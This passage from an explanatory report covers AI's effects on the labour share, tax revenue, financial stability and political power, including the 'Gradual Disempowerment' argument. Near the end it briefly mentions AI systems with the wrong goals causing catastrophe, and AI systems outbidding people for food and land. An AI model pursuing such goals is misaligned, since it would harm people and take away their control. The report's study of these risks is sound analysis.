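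The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied in his newsletter Stratechery (2026) that people will keep wanting things from other people, and that this demand will create work however capable machines become. A singer's audience, for example, may not accept a perfect imitation. But this protects the labour share only if people spend a large part of their income on such things, and in Restrepo's model supplementary work can survive even when the labour share is near zero. Critics also object that fortunes do not compound undisturbed, because heirs divide them, owners spend them or give them away, and governments tax them. The historical evidence supports this, but most of it comes from economies where governments needed their workers. Critics also point out that inequality can widen while everyone's living standards rise, which Trammell and Patel's argument does not rule out.

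### How small the effect looked in 2024

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% in total over ten years, which is far from these scenarios. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would change in that time by the average saving on each one. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and he expected companies to find it profitable to use AI in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He averaged the results of two experiments to get a saving of 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs. Despite the small productivity gain, he expected the gap between capital income and labour income to widen.

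The calculation relies on two experiments that did not include the coding agents AI laboratories now use in their research. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr (2026) describes one of them in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. College-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, and AI cut the time they needed by 40% and improved the quality by 18%, with the largest gains among those who had done worst without it. If 40% of tasks were exposed, half of them were profitable to change, and the saving were twice as large, the same method would give 5.8%, nearly nine times Acemoglu's result. That estimate would still leave out new products and scientific discoveries.

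National statistics cannot yet show which inputs are right. According to the November edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew by 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The average since 1947 is 2.2%. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to less than 0.1% a year, which is too small to distinguish from revisions to the data, since the same release changed growth for both 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 percentage points. An effect ten times larger might be visible by now if it had arrived evenly, but companies are still adopting the technology, so slow growth today would not rule out a large effect later.

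### The labour share in American statistics

Two official American series put the labour share at or near a record low, and news reports often treat them as the same number. The September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a labour share of 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times gives 49.6% for the third quarter, based on the Commerce Department's figures for gross domestic income. Because these figures come from different series, the 3.2-point difference does not show that workers' share fell by that much in one quarter.

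| | Nonfarm business series | Gross domestic income series |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Businesses, without farms, government, nonprofits or households | The whole economy |
| Work by owners of unincorporated businesses | Counts as labour, at employees' average hourly pay | Does not count as labour |
| Highest value | 66.2% (end of 1960) | About 58% (1970) |
| Second quarter of 2026, as first published | 52.8% | – |
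| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | 49.6% |

The nonfarm business series covers activity worth about 76% of American GDP, but Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, calls it "national income", as does Barr. Comparing the 1960 peak in this series with the latest value in the other would give a fall of nearly 17 points, but the true falls are about 13 points in the nonfarm business series and 8 in the other.

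Revisions also change the figures. Hiring Lab reported 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026 from preliminary data, but by August Phillips's chart showed 53.7% for the same quarter. The 52.8% figure is also out of date. On 5 November the Bureau of Labor Statistics published 53.0% for the third quarter and called it the lowest value since the series began in 1947, which can be true only if the same release revised the second quarter up to at least 53.0%. Differences of a few tenths of a point between quarters are therefore not worth explaining, but the fall over several decades is far too large to be the result of revisions.

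Gross domestic income is about $33 trillion a year, so each percentage point is worth about $330 billion. If workers received their 1970 share of today's income, they would get about $2.8 trillion more a year. This figure measures the change in how income is divided. It does not mean that pay has fallen since 1970. Nor does it mean that pay would be $2.8 trillion higher if the share had not fallen, because some of the changes that lowered the share also raised output.

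Part of the fall comes from how statisticians classify income. Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute told the Journal that more and more firms are organised as "pass-through" businesses, whose profits go straight to the owners' personal tax returns. Many partners in law firms and hedge funds receive their earnings this way, and the Commerce Department counts those earnings as profit even when they come from the partners' own work. The nonfarm business series has a similar problem with high earners, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people make the same per hour as employees in their sector. If employees average $50 an hour and a self-employed lawyer makes $500, it counts only $50 of the lawyer's hourly earnings as labour income. Barr accepts that measurement explains some of the decline, but Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation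 For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market* quotes him as still finding "a clear downward trend" after adjusting for it.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

Most of the fall in labor's share of income happened before generative AI existed. Barr puts labor's share in the nonfarm business sector between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until 2001, and Phillips's chart shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. Even if AI had caused the entire decline since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it would account for only a few of the 13 percentage points lost since 1960.

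The usual explanations for the earlier decline are cheaper computers, imports from countries such as China, weaker unions, and the growth of very productive "superstar" companies that employ few people for each dollar of sales. Karabarbounis adds that governments around the world have cut taxes on capital, which makes machines cheaper relative to workers. These causes are hard to separate because they interacted. For example, a company that could move production abroad could also more easily refuse a pay rise. Gould thinks bargaining power matters most.

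The decline has sped up since the pandemic and was especially steep over the past year, so AI could still have caused the recent part. According to the September figures for all American businesses, hourly pay was 3.5% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and output per hour was 2.1% higher. The labour cost of each unit of output therefore rose by 1.4%, while the price of each unit rose by 4.7%. The labour share is labour cost divided by price, so it fell by about 3%, or nearly two percentage points.

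The labour share fell because prices rose much faster than labour costs. Productivity grew at about its long-run rate, and total hours worked rose slightly. Widespread replacement of workers by much cheaper AI would have produced faster productivity growth and probably fewer hours. So-so automation could lower the labour share without much productivity growth, but it should also have reduced hours somewhere, and total hours did not fall.

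*Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon. Daco says the productivity gains behind today's high profit margins largely predate the AI boom, and Roytburg traces them to older forms of automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring after the pandemic. But Daco sees no reason for the labour share to stop falling at 50% if the gains keep going to a few companies. Roytburg points out that a few technology firms also captured the early gains in the 1990s, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. She adds that this may not happen on the same timetable with AI.

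AI can also lower the labour share without replacing any workers, by raising the profits of the companies that sell it. The Journal reports that domestic corporate profits rose by 23.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and reached a record 13.2% of domestic income, up from 9% in the year before the pandemic. Information-technology companies now earn about 30% of the profits of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from less than 20%. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. When income moves towards companies like Alphabet, the national labour share falls even if no company changes how it pays or employs people.

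This effect could reverse. Jason Draho of UBS Global Wealth Management expects highly profitable companies such as Nvidia to face more competition, which would reduce their margins. If the recent fall in the labour share came mainly from an investment boom, it would shrink when the boom ended, whereas a fall caused by machines taking over tasks would last. The two look the same in the national total, so an analyst has to compare industries. Machines taking over tasks should lower the labour share within the industries that use AI most, such as law and insurance, but a boom in AI suppliers' profits should not.

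### What has happened to exposed workers

Employment records are a more direct test of whether AI is replacing workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford tracked workers by age and occupation using data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the work itself and did not appear in jobs where it mostly assists workers. In their August 2026 update, the relative decline for young workers had reached 19%.

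The 19% gap measures employment in the exposed group relative to the comparison group, not the share of workers who lost their jobs. If employment grew by 10% in the comparison group and fell by 11% in the exposed group, the gap would be 19%, because 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81. Much of the gap could come from companies hiring fewer graduates without dismissing anyone. The timing also allows other explanations, since technology companies overhired during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The gap remained when the Stanford researchers compared workers within the same firm to remove shocks that hit a whole company. But this comparison is less able to rule out the effect of firms cutting mainly junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI.

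Studies of the whole labour market find very little effect of AI on jobs or pay. In July, Barr saw little evidence of economy-wide displacement, citing a survey of corporate executives by Salomé Baslandze and colleagues and a study of job postings by Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber. He accepted that AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, based on work by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records and ruled out chatbots having an average effect of more than about 1% on pay or hours. Their data end in 2024, before companies began to use AI agents widely.

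These results are compatible because young people in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. If they made up 1% of it, a 19% gap would lower total employment by about 0.2%, which is too small to distinguish from noise in monthly job statistics. Their pay is also low, so the direct effect on the labour share would be even smaller. The larger harm might come ten years later, if a profession had fewer senior people because some never got a first job in it.

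AI might also reduce pay without reducing employment. Karabarbounis told the Journal that AI can do some tasks that highly paid workers used to do. A computer science graduate might still find a job, but a worse-paid one. This would also lower the labour share, but the Stanford researchers found in 2025 that the adjustment had come almost entirely through employment rather than pay. However, employers rarely cut the wages of existing staff, so pay might fall first among people who change jobs, and average pay may not show the drop.

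### Who would receive the income

A shift from pay to profit would matter more in the United States because capital ownership there is unequal. Citing the Federal Reserve's latest Survey of Consumer Finances, Barr said in November that the richest 1% of households hold nearly $60 trillion, about a third of the country's wealth, while the poorer half hold 2%. According to the Tribune's report on the same speech, the richest 10% hold nearly three-quarters.

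In a speech four months earlier, in July, Barr had used a different Federal Reserve source, the Distributional Financial Accounts, which put the top tenth's share at 59%. The apparent rise of about 15 points between the two speeches comes from the change of source. For the poorer half, the two sources give similar figures, 2% and just under 3%.

On these figures, a one-percentage-point fall in the labour share would send roughly $110 billion a year to the richest 1% of households and less than $7 billion to the poorer half, if capital income goes to households in proportion to their wealth. The real split is probably more unequal, because much of what ordinary families own is a home, which earns nothing from AI. But retirement accounts give many middle-income households a stake in the stock market, and some of the profit goes to foreign investors. Taxes and benefits would change how much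 each group ends up with, and a smaller wage tax base would affect public budgets.

The market for AI will influence how much income there is to divide. *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (Barr, 2026) describes two scenarios. In one, competition turns AI into a cheap commodity. Small businesses can then afford the skills and information it provides, many of them need only small language models, and the gains spread widely. In the other, a few companies dominate because they have the most data and compute and can use their own AI to improve the next version. Their owners and managers become much richer, and large firms that can pay for the best systems take customers from small ones. The labour share falls and inequality grows.

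Infobae's *Un gobernador de la Reserva Federal pidió prepararse para graves trastornos* (2026) notes that Barr was not making a prediction. He spoke for himself, not for the Federal Reserve. He said that competition among AI companies has so far kept access fairly broad, but that "no one knows the degree to which its benefits will be shared". He also urged the country to prepare for serious short-term disruption in the labour market, since workers can adjust far more easily to gradual change than to sudden change.

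Present conditions have elements of each scenario, with several developers competing on price while Nvidia earns very high margins on the chips they all need. But Barr's favourable scenario would not by itself protect the labour share, and he acknowledged in July that competition alone would not reduce inequality. The production function above assumes perfect competition, and with an elasticity of 1.5 the labour share still drops from 55% to 36%. Workers would get part of the gain back through lower prices. If firms also had market power and each charged 25% more than its costs, the labour share would fall further, to 36% ÷ 1.25, or about 29%. In this example, easy substitution lowers the labour share by 19 points and monopoly pricing lowers it by another 7, so breaking up the dominant companies would recover only the 7 points.

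## Estimating the effects on public budgets and financial stability

When income moves from workers to owners, public budgets tend to weaken, because most governments tax wages more heavily than profits. People who lose their jobs also claim benefits, so spending can rise just as revenue falls. Faster growth strengthens budgets, so analysts have to compare the two effects. They also have to consider what would happen to markets and lenders if AI turned out to be worth less than investors have paid for it.

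### What a shift from pay to profits costs

The cost to the government depends on how much income moves and on the difference between the two tax rates:

revenue lost = income moved × (tax rate on pay − tax rate on capital income)

Suppose a government taxes pay at 25% and profits at 15%. If five points of GDP move from pay to profits, revenue falls by 5 × 0.10, or half a point of GDP. If pay was 60% of GDP to begin with and profits were 40%, total revenue would drop from 21% of GDP to 20.5%, and economic growth of only 2.4% would make up for the loss.

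Repeating the calculation for a real country requires effective rates, meaning the share of each kind of income that the government actually collects. Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026) puts US federal receipts at roughly $5.4 trillion a year. RAND's policy brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* attributes about 65% of federal revenue to labour, while *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, puts labour's share of federal tax at three-quarters. The same article gives an American pay bill of $16 trillion, which leaves about $17 trillion of other domestic income.

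| Five points of GDP move from pay to other income | Rate on pay | Rate on other income | Revenue lost, in points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 25% | 15% | 0.5 |
| US federal taxes, 65% from labour | 22% | 11% | 0.5 |
| US federal taxes, 75% from labour | 25% | 8% | 0.9 |

These are rough averages. "Other income" includes depreciation and the rental value of people's own homes, which the federal government does not tax, so the rate on profits alone is probably higher than the rate in the table.

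Statutory tax rates are a poor substitute for effective rates. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) contrasts the top rate of 37% on wages with 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. But both capital taxes can apply to the same profit. If a company pays 21% and its shareholder then pays 23.8% of what is left, the government gets almost 40%. Capital bears less tax in practice because companies can write off investments early, shareholders can postpone tax by not selling, and much of the ownership is held in retirement accounts and charitable endowments.

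Early write-offs are already reducing American tax revenue. The Economist reports that pre-tax corporate earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in the past year, while taxes on corporate profits fell sharply. Part of this loss is temporary, because a company that deducts the cost of a data centre now cannot deduct it in later years.

The cost also varies between countries. The Economist estimates that a ten-point fall in the labour share would cost Italy $90 billion a year in tax, and that replacing displaced workers' earnings would cost another $200 billion. Together these come to about 10% of Italian GDP, so the lost tax alone is about 3%. The American rates in the table imply a loss of only 1 to 2% of GDP for the same shift. Australia and South Korea would lose relatively little because they tax capital more heavily.

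### What happens as the labour share approaches zero

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could raise money if machines did nearly all paid work. Revenue from a tax on pay, as a share of output, is the tax rate multiplied by the labour share, which is the fraction of all income that goes to labour. When the labour share is 50%, a 22% tax raises 11% of output. If the labour share fell to 10%, the same tax would raise 2.2%, and a 60% tax would raise 6%, or less if the tax led some people to stop working. The most that any tax on pay can raise approaches zero as the labour share does.

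Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption in the first stage of their analysis, since people then still consume most of what the economy produces. People can spend only what they earn or already own, so the tax reaches the owner of a data centre as well as the people who work there. If the rate stays constant, the tax also doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend their money now or in ten years.

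In the second stage, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more AI systems. A consumption tax would miss this output, so the government would have to tax the systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting this tax to harvesting a growing resource, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%.

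The analysis describes where the tax base would end up but does not forecast when. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that demand for some human work may survive even if machines become very capable. The technology-policy think tank ITIF objects in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) that the tax base would erode only if the labour share fell dramatically and for many years, which it considers highly unlikely because displaced workers would find other jobs. But new jobs protect the tax base only if they pay enough, and the American labour share has already fallen by about eight percentage points since 1970 without mass unemployment.

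### What faster growth would offset

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how faster growth would benefit the federal budget by adjusting projections from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. It already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to business productivity growth over the next decade. The paper adds another 0.5 points a year for thirty years. GDP is then 5% higher than in the CBO's projection after ten years and 16% higher after thirty, and debt reaches 136% of GDP instead of 175%.

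Higher tax revenue contributes only 2 points of this 39-point improvement, and the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt contributes 7. The other 30 come from public spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, US law links retirees' pensions to prices, so retirees would fall further behind workers in a productivity boom. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let spending lag behind GDP, because defence and many other kinds of spending have kept pace with it for decades. If all spending kept pace, only about 9 points of the improvement would remain.

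Greater inequality can also help the budget. Dynan and colleagues' second scenario gives all the extra income to the richest fifth of households. CNews' *Гарвард предупреждает* (2026), a Russian report on the paper, says that debt then falls to 126% of GDP, because the richest fifth pay an average federal tax rate of about 26%, compared with about 21% for all households. In that scenario, pay and capital income rise together. If capital income instead grew at the expense of pay, the lower tax rates on capital income would offset some of the gain.

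The Budget Lab at Yale University has estimated that offset. In its rapid-growth scenario, federal revenue in 2030 is $216 billion (3.3%) higher than the CBO projects. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) reports that the gain would be roughly twice as large if capital and labour kept their 2026 shares of income. The shift towards capital therefore cancels about half of the gain that would otherwise occur. Axios reports that revenue barely changes in the Budget Lab's slow-growth scenario.

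Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) find in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut annual deficits by about 5 percentage points of GDP by 2036, but they expect offsetting forces, including longer lifespans, to cancel more than half of that reduction. Support for displaced workers could use up the rest. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), an earlier Budget Lab report found that strong productivity growth without mass unemployment would stop the national debt from rising as a share of the economy. Fortune (2026) adds that fully reversing the debt's rise would require the government to forgo helping the people AI displaces.

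British projections show how much a country could lose or save. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), by the UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, projects that income tax and National Insurance will bring in a steady 18½% of GDP for fifty years, while non-interest spending rises from 40% to 49%. If taxable pay fell by a tenth relative to GDP and average tax rates stayed the same, the government would lose revenue worth nearly 2% of GDP, before counting any extra tax on profits. But technology might also make hospitals more productive. Without the cost pressures that the forecaster assumes, British health spending would reach about 9% of GDP by 2075 instead of 13%. The Economist warns that public services could instead become more expensive, because public employers would have to match rising pay in more productive industries.

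### If AI works and displaces workers quickly

If AI displaced workers quickly, the budget would suffer before growth had time to help. When demand for a skill declines slowly, some people retire and new workers choose other careers, but a sudden decline causes layoffs. RAND estimates that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10–15% of the hours Americans work. A 10% loss spread evenly over 15 years is less than 1% a year, while the same loss within two years would resemble a deep recession.

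The effect on public budgets also depends on which workers lose their jobs. RAND calculates that the top tenth of earners pay 76% of individual income tax, or about a third of all federal revenue, and AI may affect many of their jobs first. It expects that displacing even 10% of high earners would affect the budget about as much as a recession.

RAND also models a 10% shock to employment under four extreme assumptions. The results are changes from existing law in percentage points of GDP, and some of them come from Freedom Bunker's account.

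| Price of AI | Displaced workers | Business taxes | Total federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price | Find new jobs | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Monopoly price | Find no new jobs | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Price close to cost | Find new jobs | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| Price close to cost | Find no new jobs | −2.1 | −1.6 |

Whether people find new work affects public budgets more than the price of AI does. In this model, monopoly still raises federal revenue because the monopolist's profits are taxable, while under competition customers keep that money through lower prices. Breaking up dominant AI companies could therefore make households better off but reduce federal revenue.

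The last row may understate the damage. RAND expects cheap AI to lower prices across the economy, which also lowers GDP in dollars. If a government owes $100 on a GDP of $100 and prices fall by 5%, its debt rises to about 105% of GDP without any new borrowing. Its revenue could fall by 5% and still be the same share of GDP. Freedom Bunker suggests this is why labour taxes rise as a share of GDP in both of RAND's cheap-AI scenarios, even the one in which displaced workers find no jobs.

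### If the investment boom collapses

Financial markets face the opposite danger, that earnings from AI will be too low to justify what companies have spent on it. Such a bust would first reduce share prices, investment and AI suppliers' profits, whereas an early sign of rapid job displacement would be lower payroll-tax receipts while profits stayed high.

A bust could also happen when AI works well. The International Monetary Fund's stability report of October 2026 finds growing evidence that AI may need less investment than expected or may bring smaller economic gains, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. If a better method let companies do the same work with half the chips, AI could keep displacing workers while the owners of half-empty data centres defaulted on their loans.

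Ian Goldin, an economist at Oxford, puts the cost of building AI data centres at $2.4 trillion in his October article for The Korea Times, and the IMF noted in April that some projections exceed $3.4 trillion by 2030. The large cloud and data-centre companies (hyperscalers) are increasingly borrowing to pay for this. They now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds (those rated relatively safe), up from less than 1% in 2024. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, is also shrinking quickly.

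Supplier financing links these companies to weaker ones. Radio Generation's *IMF warns AI investment correction, debt and cyberattacks could destabilise markets* (2026) reports that the IMF examined 14 circular deals made since 2023, involving about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. According to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish article on the same report, most of the equity went from hyperscalers to financially weaker AI companies, and the investors received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue from services and chip orders. If an AI developer could not keep its promise, the cloud company would lose its investment and a customer. It might then cancel chip orders, which would reduce the chip maker's revenue even if the chip maker had never lent to the developer.

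Falling share prices would spread the losses beyond these firms. *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (The Irish Times, October 2025) attributed around 80% of that year's gains in American shares to AI-related companies. Investors have also borrowed more to buy shares. Realtid reports that hedge funds' gross share positions and borrowing against shares have grown from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' GDP since 2024. When shares bought with borrowed money fall, lenders demand more collateral, and the investor may have to sell, which pushes prices down further. This happened in July to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund with large, concentrated bets on AI.

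Households would then spend less. If a country's households owned shares worth twice its GDP, a 25% fall in share prices would wipe out wealth equal to half a year's GDP. If people cut their annual spending by three cents for every dollar lost, demand would fall by 1.5% of GDP. Companies with fewer customers would invest less, and lenders with losses on AI bonds might refuse credit to businesses unconnected to AI.

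The IMF has become more worried as the debt has grown. Its chief economist said in October 2025 that companies were financing the boom mostly with equity, so a fall would not necessarily spread through the financial system. The New Arab reported in April 2026 that the IMF still expected an AI pullback to have a modest effect on financial stability. By October the IMF was warning that the consequences "could be global", and the Bank of England had raised similar concerns in July.

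These warnings identify weaknesses but do not give the probability or size of a crash. The IMF says the risk might be manageable on its own, and Realtid reports that banks do well in the IMF's global stress test. But Goldin expects the bubble to burst and hit retirement savings. If he is right, governments would have limited room to respond, because public debts are already high and 14 of 33 large central banks have raised interest rates since the second quarter. A bust would also reduce revenue from capital-gains tax and increase spending on unemployment benefits.

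### How far the gains could spread

Goldin also doubts that AI can produce the growth needed to repair public finances. He thinks AI can transform a fifth of the economy, so even doubling productivity there would raise output by only 20%. He expects higher electricity prices and the rising cost of caring for an ageing population to hold growth back further.

A 20% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8% a year, and it exceeds the 16% that Dynan and colleagues' faster growth produces in thirty years. The gain would be nearer 15% (2^0.2 = 1.15) if customers kept spending the same share of their income on each sector, because some workers would move to work that AI had not improved. Either gain would help the budget considerably if it came within a decade.

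AI may also reach beyond the sectors Goldin counts. Hospitals and building firms employ people to schedule, bill and order supplies, and AI can do some of that work without doing any physical work. Goldin's research group estimates that up to half of British and American jobs are vulnerable to automation, which is hard to reconcile with a technology confined to a fifth of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood go further and define transformative AI to include robots that can do essentially all physical work. Their definition helps show what would follow if such robots existed, but it isn't evidence that they will arrive soon or cost less than a care worker.

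### Countries without AI companies

A country that neither owns AI companies nor taxes their profits can lose much more revenue. In the invented example, moving five points of GDP from pay to domestic profits costs the government half a point. If employers instead pay all five points to a foreign AI supplier that owes no tax there, the government loses 5 × 25%, or 1.25 points. If the supplier charges only two points and local employers keep the other three as profit, the loss is 0.8 points. Competition between AI suppliers therefore matters even more to a customer country than to the United States, because the suppliers' excess profits leave the customer country.

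Countries that export services can also miss out on the savings from AI. When a foreign bank replaces a call centre with a chatbot, the bank keeps the savings and the call centre's country loses wages, tax and foreign currency. Goldin says that call centres employ more than 17 million people worldwide, and that Africa needs 21 million new jobs a year to keep up with population growth. Poor countries have often used simple, repetitive work as a first step towards better-paid industries, and he fears that AI will remove that step.

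Goldin reports that the World Bank disagrees, describing AI as "a rare path to greater prosperity" because poor countries could skip older technologies, as they skipped landlines for mobile phones. But mobile phones did not replace the work these countries were selling abroad. The outcome may depend on a country's current services and exports. A cheap AI medical assistant could greatly help a country with few doctors, while a country that relies on call centres could lose a major export before it has built a replacement. Goldin also notes that many emerging economies invest almost twice as much as Britain and the United States, relative to their size, and have less outdated infrastructure to replace.

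Even a country that gains from AI may depend on foreign companies for it. A supplier could raise its prices after local firms had dismissed the staff who did the work, and an outage could disrupt many firms at once. The IMF warns that growing reliance on a few critical providers, along with a lack of resources in emerging markets, makes cyberdefence harder. Open-weight models reduce dependence on any one developer, but a country still needs chips or rented computing capacity to run them.

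## Judging whether economic power becomes political power

AI could turn economic power into political power in two ways. Owners who receive a larger share of income have more to spend on candidates and lobbyists. Governments that depend less on workers' taxes and service may have less reason to listen to workers. Analysts can use election records to judge how well political spending works today. A government's declining need for its citizens is still mostly a forecast, so analysts have to test the argument behind it.

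### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep governments and markets working in their interest partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But some of the benefit comes without anyone intending it, as when governments build schools because they need skilled workers. Their case has four premises:

- Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes, consent and military service.
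- AI can remove that need.
- Competition punishes firms and states that keep people in roles that machines fill better.
- Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture make each other worse.

If all four hold, people could become rich but have little say in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could not even secure food or land, because AI systems would outbid them.

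The conclusion depends on all four premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion a 24% chance (0.7⁴). Kulveit and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their premises, so readers have to estimate them.

### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

History partly supports the idea that being needed gives people political power. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War later taxed high incomes much more heavily than countries that stayed out. But rulers have often treated people they needed terribly. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. When the Black Death made workers scarce, peasants in much of western Europe gained freedom, while landlords in much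 of eastern Europe later tightened serfdom. Being needed helped people who could leave, refuse or organise.

The history of schooling is also ambiguous. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan in support of their premise, but she traces much early mass schooling to rulers who had just faced internal revolt and wanted to teach obedience. Those rulers did need their people's compliance, but cheap surveillance might secure that without schools.

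Welfare states are the strongest counterexample. Public pensions cost the richer democracies about 8% of GDP on average, and most recipients will never work or fight again. In *How Policies Make Citizens*, the political scientist Andrea Campbell shows that American retirees protected their pensions by voting and organising. But working people pay for pensions partly because they expect to receive one, and no democracy has yet supported a majority whom nobody expects to work. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen a society that doesn't need its people.

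### Whether AI can remove the need

Governments still depend largely on people's work. Most American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and people staff the courts, the police and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over part of each of these roles. In the legal system, for example, it could draft laws and help decide cases, and the law might become too complex for citizens to use without AI's help.

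The best evidence so far is about whether AI makes it easier for governments to control people. A GeekWire column points out that total surveillance used to require large numbers of informants, and cites a study of China by Martin Beraja and colleagues in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The study found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The technology made the state less dependent on consent, but China was already authoritarian, and human police still had to make the arrests.

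### Whether competition forces everyone to follow

A firm that keeps expensive staff can lose customers to one that does not. States also face competitive pressure, but less directly. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He expects unemployed citizens to campaign for a larger share of AI's output, and fears that democracies that grant it will fall behind governments that don't.

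How far they would fall behind depends on the cost. Consumer spending is now about 70% of American GDP. If AI raised output tenfold, the same standard of living would take 7% of GDP. A state might tolerate that burden for a long time, since countries already survive with much larger differences in what they spend on welfare and defence. But citizens would probably want a higher standard of living than today's, and the supply of land would not grow tenfold.

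*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed online critique of the paper, doubts that competition would be so hard to control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few people would have to agree on limits, and they would meet again and again. Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two states each gain 3 a year if both keep people in charge and 1 a year if neither does. A state that breaks the agreement gains 5 in that year, and afterwards both get 1. If δ is the value today of a gain of 1 next year, keeping the agreement pays when

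3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ 0.5. Governments that care about the future at all would meet that condition. But the calculation assumes that each state can see what the other is doing and can retaliate. If one year of faster automation gave a permanent lead, there would be no later rounds in which to punish the cheat, and the agreement would probably fail.

### Whether the losses reinforce each other

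Companies already use money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues add that the obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. A government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income repairs people's finances but also gains leverage over them. The legal scholar Stephen Holmes (2026) similarly worries that people in a society living on stipends could keep consuming but lose their role as citizens, because they would depend on income they neither own nor govern.

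Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an ideology even without healthy human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still choose what to watch and read, and would copy those who were visibly doing well. That seems right for ideas that quickly do visible harm, but less so for habits that damage people slowly.

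In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out protest, conflict and organised resistance. People react to what they expect a technology to do, often before it does it. To see how resistance could limit the losses, suppose that losing one unit of economic influence leads people to lose half a unit of political influence, and vice versa. An initial economic loss of 1 then grows to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, and stops. Nobody has measured either effect, but the loss grows without limit only if the two multiplied together equal 1 or more, and resistance lowers both.

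### Who would keep power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that humanity as a whole would not lose power. If human work became worthless, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and redistribute the money. People who lost their jobs would also keep their legal right to vote. And if developers had built AI systems that were truthful and served their users, those systems would warn everyone, including presidents, that they were losing control. The critique estimates that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite such systems are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

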